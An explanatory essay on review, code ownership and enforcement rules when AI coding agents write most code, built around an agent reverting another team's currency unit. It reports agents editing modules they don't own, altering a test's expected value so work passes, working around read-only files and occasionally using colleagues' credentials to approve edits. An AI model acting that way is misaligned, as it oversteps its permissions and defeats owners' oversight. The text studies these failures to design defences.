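Anthropic's own figures make the objection stronger. Customers told the company that their developers were stretched thin and only skimmed many pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16% of Anthropic's own pull requests got substantive review comments before it introduced an automated reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. The reviewer is a team of agents that looks for bugs and tries to filter out false alarms. It found something in 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines, and engineers marked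 less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. It once flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken login for a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it on their own.

These figures come from a product announcement, and the 16% may not describe review before agents, because code output per engineer had grown by 200% over the preceding year and reviewers were already under pressure. The 54% includes the automated reviewer's comments, so it doesn't mean that people now read more closely. The comparison is still a good reason not to overrate human review. If the aim is only to find bugs, an automated reviewer that comments on half of all changes may well do better than people who comment on a sixth.

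But a person who skims a pull request and approves it without substantive comments has at least seen its title and the list of files, could have refused it, and can be asked about it later. If that person is from the accounts team, a glance at `accounts/balance.py` may be enough for them to stop the return to euros. Anthropic's automated reviewer doesn't approve pull requests, which the announcement calls "still a human call". All 44 Google respondents agreed that review was valuable overall, even though hardly any of them had just had a bug found.

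A weak check can also matter a great deal when repairs set off further repairs. In the earlier model, a chain averaged 10 writes when each write broke two modules and agents repaired 45% of those failures across a boundary. Suppose that owners glance at these repairs and stop only one in five. The share of failures that lead to a cross-boundary repair falls from 45% to 36%, and the average chain becomes

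$$\frac{1}{1 - 2 \times 0.36} \approx 3.6 \text{ writes.}$$

The owners miss four out of five repairs and still shorten the average chain by almost two thirds. The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that an agent doesn't retry a repair in another form after an owner refuses it. If the chains were shorter to begin with, the same quick review would shorten them much less.

### Review under a heavier load

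The most detailed evidence on how much of even this weak check survives when agents write most of the code comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

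The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, which is 2.09 times the baseline of early 2025. AI was probably not responsible for all of this. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they attributed an increase of about 1.46 times to it. The company's total volume grew more than the output per developer, and the number of reviewers didn't keep up:

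| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the shares and volumes cover roughly the same months, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Silent approvals stayed at around half of all pull requests, so each reviewer gave about twice as many of them.

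The share of pull requests that merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change declined a little. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. A lenient reviewer lets more through, so the merge rate is a weak measure of code quality, and the rate of reverts misses defects that nobody has traced to a change. If an accounts function went back to euros and nobody noticed, neither figure would change. The study also doesn't record whether the people who reviewed a change owned the code.

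When people do review AI-written code, they seem to review it at least as thoroughly as human-written code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on pull requests from four of five agents than on those from people. The agents' requests merged faster on average, though, possibly because their tasks were narrower. These findings suggest that code is getting less review mainly because there is more of it.

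Review rates also depend on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of the difference comes from the people and their projects. In repositories active throughout, it fell less, to 40%.

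In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, but 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Both figures are self-reported, and the first suits a sponsor that sells an independent reviewer. Even so, when they review such code, 58% grasp the intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change might reach. A reviewer on the payments team would need that context to see that a one-line edit in accounts also changes the monthly list of unpaid bills.

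## Review by other agents, and which changes still reach a person

If developers can't read every change, a company can let agents do most of the reading and save people's time for the changes that look risky. The Anthropic team that develops Claude Code works this way. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Lunt, 2026). The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It also wants no rise in incidents or reverts (merged changes that somebody later undoes).

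### One change through the process

Suppose the subscription company copied this process, and the payments agent has finished its work on refunds by instalment. Its changes include the edit that makes `get_balance` return euros again.

Before the agent opens a pull request, it runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that looks for suspicious code) and shows their output. A second agent then reviews the changed lines without seeing the first agent's conversation, so it doesn't start from the conclusion that `get_balance` was broken, though it may reach the same one.

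CI then repeats the checks on every platform and blocks the merge if any fail. If accounts has a test that expects cents, CI blocks the edit unless the payments agent also changes that test. Suppose accounts has no such test.

Next, several agents search the pull request for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and only findings with enough votes appear as comments. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, the reviewers check the change against the whole repository and the pull request's stated purpose to see whether it solves the problem and whether it breaks anything else. The edit to `get_balance` does well on both checks, because the charges and the monthly list of unpaid bills are right again. A reviewer might object that refunds don't require a change in accounts, but it would have trouble calling the edit a bug.

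A separate security review follows. An open finding from either review blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the discussion with a reason. An automated classifier then determines how many people must approve the change.

Once approved, the pull request enters a merge queue, which applies it to the latest main version and runs every check again. This catches two changes that pass separately but fail together, if a test covers the combination. New behaviour usually starts behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get it first, then the public does, in two stages. The author and a colleague on call watch for trouble and can turn off the flag, merge a fix or revert the change. An edit to an existing function such as `get_balance` affects all its callers at once unless the agent puts that edit behind a flag too.

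### Which changes a person has to approve

The classifier reads each change and assigns it to one of three levels of risk, which @IT lists with examples:

| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
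| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can send a change to a person even when the first doesn't require it. A person must always approve changes to some paths, presumably particular files or folders. A fixed rule like this is cruder than a classifier, but it doesn't depend on how well a model understands the change.

The edit to `get_balance` would probably count as medium risk, so one person would have to approve it, though not necessarily someone from accounts. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a lesson for companies adopting AI review, also calls for a merge rule that requires a code owner's approval. The rule has to be in the repository's settings because, as Anthropic's *Work with GitHub* warns, "Claude can lose track of" a request not to merge that is written into the task.

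In Anthropic's own repositories, owners can choose which low-risk changes merge on automated checks alone, which amounts to consenting to those changes in advance. If the accounts team has decided that wording changes in its module don't need human review, an AI reviewer that checks such a change is acting for the accounts team, and the change isn't an unreviewed write. It would be an unreviewed write if the payments team had made that decision for the accounts module.

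The process still lacks a circuit breaker that would tighten approvals automatically when reverts or incidents rise. The team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person reviewing them.

### What the fall in reverts can show

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code's repository more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is some evidence that having machines do most of the reading in code review was not a disaster, because the share of reverts would probably have risen if it had been.

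These figures don't show that fewer faulty changes got through. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would rise by a fifth ($2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$). Since Anthropic gives both changes only as minimums, the actual number could have gone up or down.

The figures come from the company that sells the reviewer, and no control group kept the old process over the same months. The mix of changes may also have shifted. As an invented example, suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. In September it merges 1,000 of the same kind and again reverts 50, but it also merges 1,000 small changes to documentation and wording and reverts 10 of those. The share reverted falls to 60 in 2,000, or 3%, a drop of 40% even though review has not improved. Such a shift is plausible because agents make small changes easier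 to produce. Better models could also have lowered the share by writing better code.

The revert figures also miss faults that nobody notices, as at the company that He and colleagues studied. When the team notices a fault, it may turn off a flag or merge a repair, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. The September changes had also been in use for only a few weeks when the post appeared on 15 October, so the figures may undercount their reverts unless the team allowed for this.

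To find what its reviewer misses, the team collects pull requests that caused incidents or that it had to revert, and engineers who know the code confirm each bug and its location. The reviewer runs on this collection every day, and the team rescores the reviewer whenever a prompt, tool or model changes. This is a good way to test whether the reviewer would now catch a known fault, but the collection can't include faults that nobody has noticed.

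### From comments to approvals

Anthropic launched the public version of this reviewer in March 2026 and announced that it would not approve pull requests. Anthropic's *Code Review*, documentation from that summer, describes an even more limited role than the reviewer has inside the company. The reviewer's findings neither approved nor blocked a pull request, and customers who wanted serious findings to stop a merge had to set that up separately.

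By November the company had changed its position. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a new set of agents, including Claude Approvals, which can approve routine changes under a policy that the customer's team writes and keeps in the repository. The policy can require a person in certain cases, and it can rely on the AI reviewer's findings or on classifiers that the team describes in plain language. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode before making the agent's approval a condition for merging. It also warns that the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

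Other companies had already let agents approve code. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an in-house system in which up to seven specialised reviewers report to a coordinating agent. The system approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious faults. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a similar ability for Copilot in September, although it is off by default.

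One of Claude Ship's agents, PR Steward, repairs failing CI checks and merge conflicts and responds to review comments. It can't approve or merge anything. After each push, it posts a comment that explains what it changed and how to undo it, and a developer can stop it with a short command. This is better than a silent edit because the explanation remains available after the agent's session ends.

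But the comment appears on the pull request that PR Steward is repairing. If the agent restored euros in accounts to get the refunds through CI, the payments team would see the explanation, but the accounts team would see it only if somebody asked them for a review. And if the approval policy treated the edit as routine, one agent could write the change, another repair it and a third approve it without any person looking at the line in accounts.

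Anthropic gives an example in which the system worked well. A customer had misunderstood documentation that implied a certain key gave access to data it didn't cover. A product manager asked Claude Tag, the agent that staff call from Slack, whether a fix was under way, and the agent opened a pull request. Code Review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals accepted the change, and it merged the same evening. The change was low-risk, and someone responsible for that kind of text had seen it.

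### Reviewers that share the author's mistakes

An AI reviewer may be the same model as the author or a closely related one. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty. If the reviewer misses 20% of the faulty changes, 2% of all changes are faulty and still pass review. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the author and misses 70% of the faulty changes, the figure is 7%.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. Let $s$ be the share of faults that come from a mistake which the author and all the reviewers have in common, such as a belief that `get_balance` ought to return euros. Every reviewer misses those. Suppose each reviewer also misses 20% of the other faults, independently of the rest. With $n$ reviewers, the share of all changes that pass with a fault is

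$$0.1 \times \left(s + (1-s) \times 0.2^n\right).$$

A single reviewer misses 70% of the faults if $s$ is 0.625. The table compares this with reviewers who share no mistakes with the author:

| Number of reviewers | Faulty changes that pass, no shared mistakes | Faulty changes that pass, $s = 0.625$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 6.3% |

The last column never falls below 6.25%, however many reviewers the company adds. The numbers are illustrative, and the real value of $s$ surely varies between projects and kinds of fault.

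The Claude Code team gives its reviewing agents a fresh context, so the author's reasoning can't lead them into the same mistakes. Using a different model for review might remove other sources of shared mistakes, if the two models have different weaknesses. Neither helps when the mistake comes from something that every reviewer reads, such as an outdated comment in the code or a misleading task description. For `get_balance`, the most useful second opinion would come from someone who knows why the accounts team switched to cents.

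Another review will find some of the bugs that earlier reviews missed, because not every miss is a shared blind spot. On one of Anthropic's internal pull requests, an AI reviewer and an agent went through more than 50 rounds of comments and repairs in one night. The team traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% of it had been there since the first review. The reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time. These bugs belong to the part of the formula that shrinks as $n$ grows. Bugs in the other part would never have shown up in this check.

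The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Fewer rounds save a lot of work, especially because agents act on every small remark, but they don't prove that the first review finds more. A team can also reduce the number of rounds by telling the reviewer to raise fewer issues in repeat reviews, and Anthropic's documentation suggests suppressing new minor remarks after the first review. The Claude Code team therefore also tracks how many known bugs the reviewer catches.

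Anthropic's best-known accuracy figure, that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, measures false alarms, not missed bugs. If a finding needs several votes before it appears, developers see fewer false alarms, but the agents may also discard a real bug that only one of them recognized.

The public reviewer also gives large or complex pull requests more agents and a deeper read, and trivial ones a light pass. In Anthropic's March figures, it found issues in 31% of pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines, averaging 0.5 issues per pull request, compared with 7.5 in those with more than 1,000 changed lines. Less code should contain fewer issues, but a reactive repair can be a single line that affects every module calling the function it changes, so its size is a poor guide to how closely it should be reviewed.

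### A correct edit that its owner doesn't want

Even an AI reviewer that missed no bugs could approve the return to euros. The accounts team's reason for choosing cents may appear only in the task it gave its agent. If so, a reviewer that compares the code with the rest of the repository could not learn that the edit undoes a decision.

Owners can tell the reviewer what matters to them in a file called REVIEW.md, which Code Review prioritizes over its default guidance. The accounts team could write there that all balances are in whole cents and that any change of unit is a serious fault. The reviewer would then represent the owner reasonably well on this point, and would probably check it more reliably than a tired colleague. But the team has to foresee the edits it would object to, and it can't list them all, because a long file dilutes the rules that matter most.

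AI review can also help an owner who isn't there. Code Review separately labels bugs that predate the pull request. While reviewing a change to encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, it found an older bug in neighbouring code that silently wiped a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation. If the payments agent had left accounts alone and only corrected its own calculation, a reviewer like this might have noticed that reports still printed cents as euros, which the people reviewing the refunds would have had little reason to check.

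Anthropic's lesson for companies is that people should judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. Both are good questions, but the answer to the first depends on whose plan it is. The payments developer can truthfully confirm that the edit serves the plan for refunds, even though the accounts team had a different plan.

Something similar, though apparently harmless, happened on the Claude Code team. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, recounts that a colleague's Claude found and fixed an issue that was waiting for Cat Wu, a member of the team. She learned of the fix when her own Claude found that the change had already landed. It may have been what she wanted, but she had no chance to choose a different solution.

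Asking an agent about the code afterwards solves only part of this problem. Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete picture of the program, and the team doesn't think anybody needs one. When members want to understand a part of it, they ask Claude to write an explanation, which takes a few minutes and reflects the current code. If the accounts team did this after the payments agent's edit, it would correctly learn that `get_balance` returns euros, but it might not realise that somebody had reversed its decision unless it also asked about the history.

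### "You land it, you own it"

The Claude Code team's norm for merged changes is "You land it, you own it." If a small or medium change causes trouble, whoever merged it normally fixes it. Incident reviews then look at the whole system, including which layer of checks should have caught the fault, rather than trying to blame an individual.

To "own" a change here means to be responsible for its consequences. The payments developer who merges the refunds would own the change to `get_balance`, while the accounts team would still own the function. The norm gives the accounts team somebody to ask when it discovers the edit, but no say before the merge. The developer may also read the list of changed files more carefully, knowing they might have to repair a fault.

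Many companies seem to hold executives, rather than developers, responsible for AI-generated code that breaks a live system. In a survey by CloudBees, which sells software for building and releasing code, 46% of technology leaders placed that responsibility on the chief technology officer or the head of engineering, and only 7% placed it on the developer who shipped the pull request. An executive can answer for the company's policy while a developer repairs the fault, but the executive is unlikely to know why an agent changed a line in the accounts code.

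The norm is easiest to apply when a person merges the change. But Willison reported that Claude Tag lands most of the team's product engineering pull requests. For those, "you" could mean the person who asked for the change or the person who approved it, and a low-risk change may have no human approver. A company that copies the norm would do well to record one responsible person for every change an agent lands.

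### Repairs after the merge

Claude Code has its own repository, which works differently from Anthropic's main repository, where there are more than 30,000 merges a day. *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, a French report on the company's in-house version control system, says that hundreds or even thousands of changes can merge into the main repository during a single test run. A traditional merge queue would struggle with this volume. At 30,000 merges a day, about 21 changes merge every minute, so a 20-minute test run would overlap with more than 400 of them. A queue that locked the repository and tested one change at a time would merge only 72 a day. Queues can test changes in batches, but one bad change can then hold up many good ones.

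Anthropic therefore tests after merging, and Claude quickly repairs any conflicts the tests reveal, @IT reports. In Claude Code's repository, the merge queue would block the second of two incompatible changes, and its author would normally repair it in the same pull request, where the reviewers can see the repair. In the main repository, both changes have already been merged into the code that other agents start from, and the repair may touch work whose authors have moved on.

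The difference may be small for customers, because tests run before the software reaches them either way. It matters more for the owners, because undoing a merge becomes harder as others build on it. If a test fails an hour after a merge, about 1,250 more changes will have gone in. Most will be unrelated to the fault, but a few may already depend on the faulty code. It is then tempting to add another repair on top instead of going back to ask the owner what the code was supposed to do.

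@IT doesn't mention who reviews Claude's repairs or whether the owners of the repaired code hear about them. Engineers on Scion, the version control system itself, "still review every change request" but examine its intent and no longer read each line, according to Anthropic's post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts. That is a team of seven reviewing changes to its own system, so it doesn't show how anyone reviews repairs across a repository with 30,000 merges a day.

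Scion's per-directory permissions could help, and so could the code review tool, which can distinguish a change to comments from a change to sensitive logic. The subscription company could use such a system to let the payments agent read the accounts module but not change it. It could also let a repairing agent correct comments anywhere, but make every change to the logic of `get_balance` wait for the accounts team. @IT describes what the system supports, but not how Anthropic sets the permissions of agents that repair conflicts. An agent that repairs conflicts anywhere in the repository needs write access to many directories, and the owners of those directories may have good reasons to refuse it.

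The Scion team also uses Claude agents, nicknamed "superfans", to monitor the health of individual components. They check logs and measurements for unusual behaviour and report to a Slack channel. A superfan might quickly notice if the payments module began charging customers a hundred times too much. It would have less reason to report that `get_balance` was returning euros again, because every bill would look normal.

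## Ownership rules for agents and how they are enforced

An ownership rule can block an unwanted edit to the accounts team's code because the team hasn't agreed to it, even if the edit works. A reviewer looking for bugs would have little reason to stop that edit. To write an ownership rule, a company has to decide who may change a module and what happens to a change that lacks the owner's consent.

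### Strong, weak and collective ownership

Martin Fowler's *Code Ownership* (2006) describes three schemes. Under strong ownership, only a module's owner may change it. Other developers have to ask the owner for changes, and can send a finished patch to speed things up. Under weak ownership, each module still has an owner, but other developers may change it too. InfoQ's *Meeting the Challenge of Collective Code Ownership* summarizes the third scheme, collective ownership, as having no individual owners.

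Fowler's weak ownership lets people change code they don't own without the owner's prior permission, but *The Crucible of Great Teams* uses the term for a stricter rule, under which the owner must agree to the change. Only the stricter rule lets the owner judge a change before it takes effect, so it is the one that matters for oversight.

Strong ownership causes trouble when an owner is on holiday for two weeks and somebody needs a change to their code. An agent that owns a module is always available, though it may not know why the accounts team switched to cents. If the owners are people, agents lengthen their queue. For example, if other teams' agents request 30 changes to accounts a day and the team can handle 20, 50 requests will be waiting after five working days. But agents also make strong ownership easier in one respect, because the payments agent can attach a tested patch to its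 request with little effort. The accounts team then only has to read the patch, which is about as much work as it would have under weak ownership with permission.

According to *The Art of Agile Development*, under collective ownership anyone may change anything without waiting and should fix the problems they find, with unit tests as a safety net. By that standard, the payments agent would be right to make `get_balance` return euros again, since it found a problem and the payments tests pass afterwards. Developers should also ask the local expert to join them when they work on unfamiliar code, but an agent can skip that step without anyone noticing.

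Industrial Logic's *Collective Code Ownership and Conway's Law* warns that organisations in which everybody owns one codebase often take much longer to diagnose a fault. Diagnosis is probably even harder when the agent session that made a change has ended. Carlini's sixteen agents worked more or less under collective ownership, and they produced a usable compiler but frequently broke existing functions. That may be acceptable when all the agents serve one principal and no other team's decision is affected.

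A team can also change its ownership scheme. In *Shifting To Code Ownership* (2006), Fowler retells a colleague's story of moving a team from collective to weak ownership because a couple of developers were programming without discipline. The colleague says the move, combined with candid feedback, increased the team's velocity. A company whose agents stray from their tasks has a similar reason to switch, though one anecdote about people is limited evidence that switching would help.

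### How a CODEOWNERS file works

GitHub has supported a form of weak ownership since GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) announced automatic review requests for owned files. The owners stand in a text file called CODEOWNERS. The subscription company's file might look like this:

```
*             @shop/platform
/accounts/    @shop/accounts
/payments/    @shop/payments
/reports/     @shop/reports
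/.github/     @shop/platform
```

Each line pairs a pattern with one or more owners. Suppose the payments agent opens its pull request on refunds, which changes `payments/refunds.py` and `accounts/balance.py`. Under the rules in GitHub's *About code owners*, the following happens:

1. GitHub looks for CODEOWNERS in the `.github` folder, then in the top folder, then in `docs`, and uses the first one it finds. It reads the version on the branch that the pull request would change, so the payments agent can't escape the accounts team by deleting that team's line in the same pull request.
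2. GitHub compares each changed file with the patterns, and the last pattern that matches wins. The first line matches every file, but the line for `/accounts/` comes later, so the accounts team owns `accounts/balance.py` and the platform team doesn't.
3. GitHub requests reviews from the accounts and payments teams, unless the pull request is still a draft.
4. The merge waits for these teams only if an administrator has switched on required reviews and also the option that requires a code owner's approval. Otherwise the payments team can merge without an answer from accounts.
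5. If the option is on, one approval from any of a file's listed owners is enough.

The last step matters if the accounts team lists both a developer and its agent's user account as owners, because the agent's approval alone would then be enough. On GitCode, another hosting platform, a project can instead require every listed owner to approve (*Code Owners Review Settings*).

A small mistake in the file can remove an owner. If somebody adds `*.py @shop/python` as the last line, the Python team becomes the owner of every Python file in the repository, and the accounts team no longer owns `balance.py`. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if a line names a team that doesn't exist or lacks write access. It highlights invalid lines only when someone opens the file. A company can also exempt a folder on purpose by listing it without an owner, which lets anyone with write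 access approve changes there.

The CODEOWNERS file can be free of errors and still be out of date. *CODEOWNERS-Aware Escalation for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a developer's blog post, points out that a file may have a listed owner even though the real expert changed teams months ago. It suggests regularly checking for owners who haven't reviewed anything in their folders for 60 to 90 days.

These rules apply only to pull requests. On a developer's machine, CODEOWNERS is an ordinary text file and doesn't restrict who can write where. If each agent has its own worktree, code owners can block a change before other agents build on it. In a shared directory, the accounts team can still keep the change back to euros out of the main version, but it can't undo the work that other agents have already based on it.

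### Finding everyone whose consent a change needs

CODEOWNERS covers the owners of the files that a change edits. The reports team owned none of those files when `get_balance` switched to cents, yet its list of unpaid bills became wrong. A fuller rule would also include the owners of any code that calls a function whose interface contract changes:

```python
def consent_needed(change, writer):
    needed = set()
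    for file in change.files:
        needed |= owners(file)
    for function in change.altered_contracts:
        for file in files_that_call(function):
            needed |= owners(file)
    return needed - {writer}
```

Here `writer` is the team whose agent made the change. The program looks up the owners of the changed files, adds the owners of callers if a contract has changed, and removes the writer's own team. If the result is empty, no other team has to agree, though the writer's team may still want to review the change.

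For the `get_balance` example, the rule gives these results:

| Change | Consent needed, by file path alone | Consent needed, with callers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent switches `get_balance` to cents | nobody | payments, reports |
| Payments agent makes `get_balance` return euros again | accounts | accounts, reports |
| Payments agent removes its multiplication by 100 | nobody | nobody |
| Payments agent changes the expected value in its own test | nobody | nobody |
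| Accounts agent adds a new function that returns cents | nobody | nobody |

Path matching alone fails on the first change, which caused all the problems, because the accounts agent edited only accounts files and no other team had to approve it. If the rule also includes callers, both other teams learn about the new unit before the change merges, and the reports team can correct its list even though no test covers it.

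The rule has to apply to that first change. If the company introduces it only after the payments test has failed, the payments agent can remove its multiplication by 100 without changing a contract, so nobody tells the reports team. The rule would also let the payments agent change the expected value in its own test, which is the most harmful of its options, so changes still need to be checked for correctness even when other teams consent to them.

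The two-phase change in the last row of the table, which Google's developers used, can keep the reports team from using its veto as a caller to block the change to cents forever. The accounts team first adds a new function, which alters no existing contract, and deletes the old one once it has no callers left, so neither step needs another team's consent. Payments and reports only have to agree to the edits that move their own modules to the new function.

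Detecting that a contract has changed at all is harder for a program. After the switch to cents, `get_balance` has the same name, takes the same input and still returns a number. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates part of this check. A leader agent divides a project into modules and gives each module to one worker agent, which records the module's public functions in a contract. When the worker submits its code, a checker compares the code with the contract without running it. The check covers names, parameters, declared types and the structure of returned data, but not behaviour.

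Such a checker would detect the switch to cents if the contract declared a decimal number and the new code declared a whole number. If the code declared no type, the checker would probably miss the switch. The accounts team could help by declaring a type called `Euros` or `Cents`, so that the checker compares units too. A more cautious company could treat every edit to a function that other modules call as a possible change of contract. It would then miss fewer changes of unit, but owners would get a request each time somebody made a function slightly faster, and they might start approving requests without reading them.

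The program also has to find the callers. A text search for `get_balance` finds direct calls but may miss a module that reads balances from an exported file. In Xue and colleagues' system, worker agents register the functions they depend on. If a contract changes, the system marks the registered workers as out of date and doesn't let them finish until they have read the new version and registered again. The workers have to adapt their own code and can't refuse the change, but this works better than sending a message that an agent may never open. A company could ask for consent when the system marks workers as out of date. It would have to keep the registrations after the agents finish, or the reports team wouldn't be asked when no agent was working on its module.

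Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, teams using AECP scored 28.2% higher than teams that exchanged free-form messages and 10.6% higher than a single agent, though they used about 46% more tokens than the single agent. In one set of runs, revised interfaces led to notices in 62% of the tasks, so agents did change contracts while others were relying on them. The comparison covers the whole system, which also passes on agents' findings about the code, so it doesn't show how much the rule on revised contracts contributed to the scores. The agents also built new libraries from written descriptions, with no outside team to object to a change.

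### Where a rule can stop an edit

A company can enforce an ownership rule at several points between the agent's plan and the main version of the code:

| Method | When it acts | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | Before the agent writes | Edits that the agent recognises as forbidden | The agent ignores, misreads or works around it |
| File permission | When the agent writes | Writes to a blocked folder, even in a shared directory | The agent finds another way in, or the task really needs the edit |
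| Check on the diff | After the agent has finished | Changed files outside the allowed folders | Harmful edits inside those folders pass, as do effects outside Git |
| Merge rule | Before the merge | Changes that lack the owner's approval | It comes too late in a shared directory, and the owner may be out of date or careless |

Instructions are easy to write, but in Lim and Neo's audits, one current model sometimes broke even a rule that covered the exact case. Without such a rule, all three models usually tried to get around a read-only file, so file permissions offer little protection if the agent's own account can change them. Either a server or the program that runs the agent has to enforce the restriction, for example through access rules for individual directories, which Anthropic's Scion supports.

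Mopathi (2026), in *How I Run Two AI Coding Agents on One Codebase*, recommends giving each agent a short file that lists the folders it may change and those it may not. When the agent finishes, a program gets the names of the changed files from Git and compares them with that list. Mopathi trusts this check more than the agent's own statement that it stayed within its folders. In the example, the program would find `accounts/balance.py` among the payments agent's changes and reject the changes before anyone reviewed them.

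Mopathi's command compares commits, so it misses files that the agent has changed but not yet committed. It also can't detect changes the agent made to a test database. In a shared directory, the list of changed files may include several agents' work. The file that lists the allowed folders needs protection too, or an agent could extend its own limits. Mopathi gives no figures on how often such a check catches anything.

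The merge rule is the hardest to avoid if the agent's account can't bypass it, but it only works if the approver is correctly identified. An agent could approve its own edit by using the credentials of someone on the accounts team. In the audits, models occasionally used a colleague's credentials.

In a shared directory, only file permissions can reliably block an edit before other agents read it. With separate worktrees, a company can probably let agents edit code they don't own. The payments agent could test a change to accounts in its own copy and, if it works, send it to the accounts team as a patch, while the merge rule keeps it out of the main version. An instruction is still useful there because it saves the agent from doing work that the merge rule would reject. The reports team would not have learned about the switch to cents through any of these methods if the methods had compared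 only folder names, because catching it requires the longer list of owners that includes callers.

### Files that several teams have to change

Some files don't naturally belong to any module. For example, almost every task may need a new entry in the list of libraries the program uses. If each team owns part of this file, agents constantly write to one another's parts, but if nobody owns it, any agent can upgrade a library for everybody.

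Mopathi reserves such files, including dependency lists, database changes, CI settings, shared data formats and public interfaces, for an integration task separate from the individual agents' tasks. A single agent or person can then make these edits together and test the result, but everyone else has to wait for the edits. An agent assigned this task also gains write access to some of the most influential files in the repository, so it should probably make only changes that a module's owner has requested.

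One integration task doesn't have to mean one owner. The files differ in who suffers from a bad edit, which suggests the following division, though none of these studies has tested it:

| File | Possible owner | Who else should consent |
|---|---|---|
| List of libraries | Platform team | Teams that use a library, if its version changes |
| Database schema | Team whose module writes the data | Teams whose modules read it |
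| CI settings | A person on the platform team | Teams whose tests would no longer run |
| Test of a module's behaviour | Team that relies on that behaviour | Nobody, unless several teams rely on it |
| CODEOWNERS | Repository administrator | Any team that would lose files |

Libraries and schemas resemble interfaces. Adding a library usually affects only the team that wants it, but upgrading one can change the behaviour of every module that uses it, so the algorithm can treat those modules as callers.

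Ownership is least obvious for tests because a test can sit in one team's folder and protect another team. Suppose the reports team writes a test that expects `get_balance` to return euros and puts it in the accounts folder with the function's other tests. By its path, the test belongs to accounts, so the accounts agent could change the expected value when it switches the function to cents. A line in CODEOWNERS can give that file to the reports team if it comes after the line for `/accounts/`. The accounts agent could then change the function, but it would need the reports team's approval to change the test.

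An agent that can change CI settings or CODEOWNERS can switch off the checks on its own work, so a person should approve those changes. GitHub recommends giving CODEOWNERS itself an owner, and says the safest option is to keep the file in `.github` and make the repository's owner its code owner. The last line of the example file does much the same, but names the platform team. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the target branch, so an agent can't benefit from a change to the ownership rules until that change is merged.

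### Roles for the length of one task

An ownership file applies to every task in the same way, while the files that an agent needs to edit or read vary from task to task. Eun and colleagues therefore propose Boundary Contracts, which give files one of four roles for a single task:

- Editable files are open to change.
- Inspect-only files may help the agent understand the task, but it should leave them as they are.
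- Required files have to be part of the finished change, for example a test that the request didn't mention.
- Protected files must stay unchanged.

For refunds by instalment, the payments module could be editable, `accounts/balance.py` inspect-only, a refund test required, and CODEOWNERS protected. The payments agent could still read `get_balance` to find out why its test fails. In WideSWE, an agent that couldn't see the other repository guessed the wrong database table, which is a good reason to restrict writing more tightly than reading.

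In the pilot, a separate agent drew up a boundary for each task from general knowledge about the repository, such as which files usually change together and what a certain kind of change tends to involve. It didn't see the expected solution. Eun and colleagues selected 40 maintenance tasks in one company's repository of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The same Codex-based agent did each task once with the boundary and once without it, with the following results:

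| Result over 40 tasks | Without boundary | With boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded edits | 56 | 22 |
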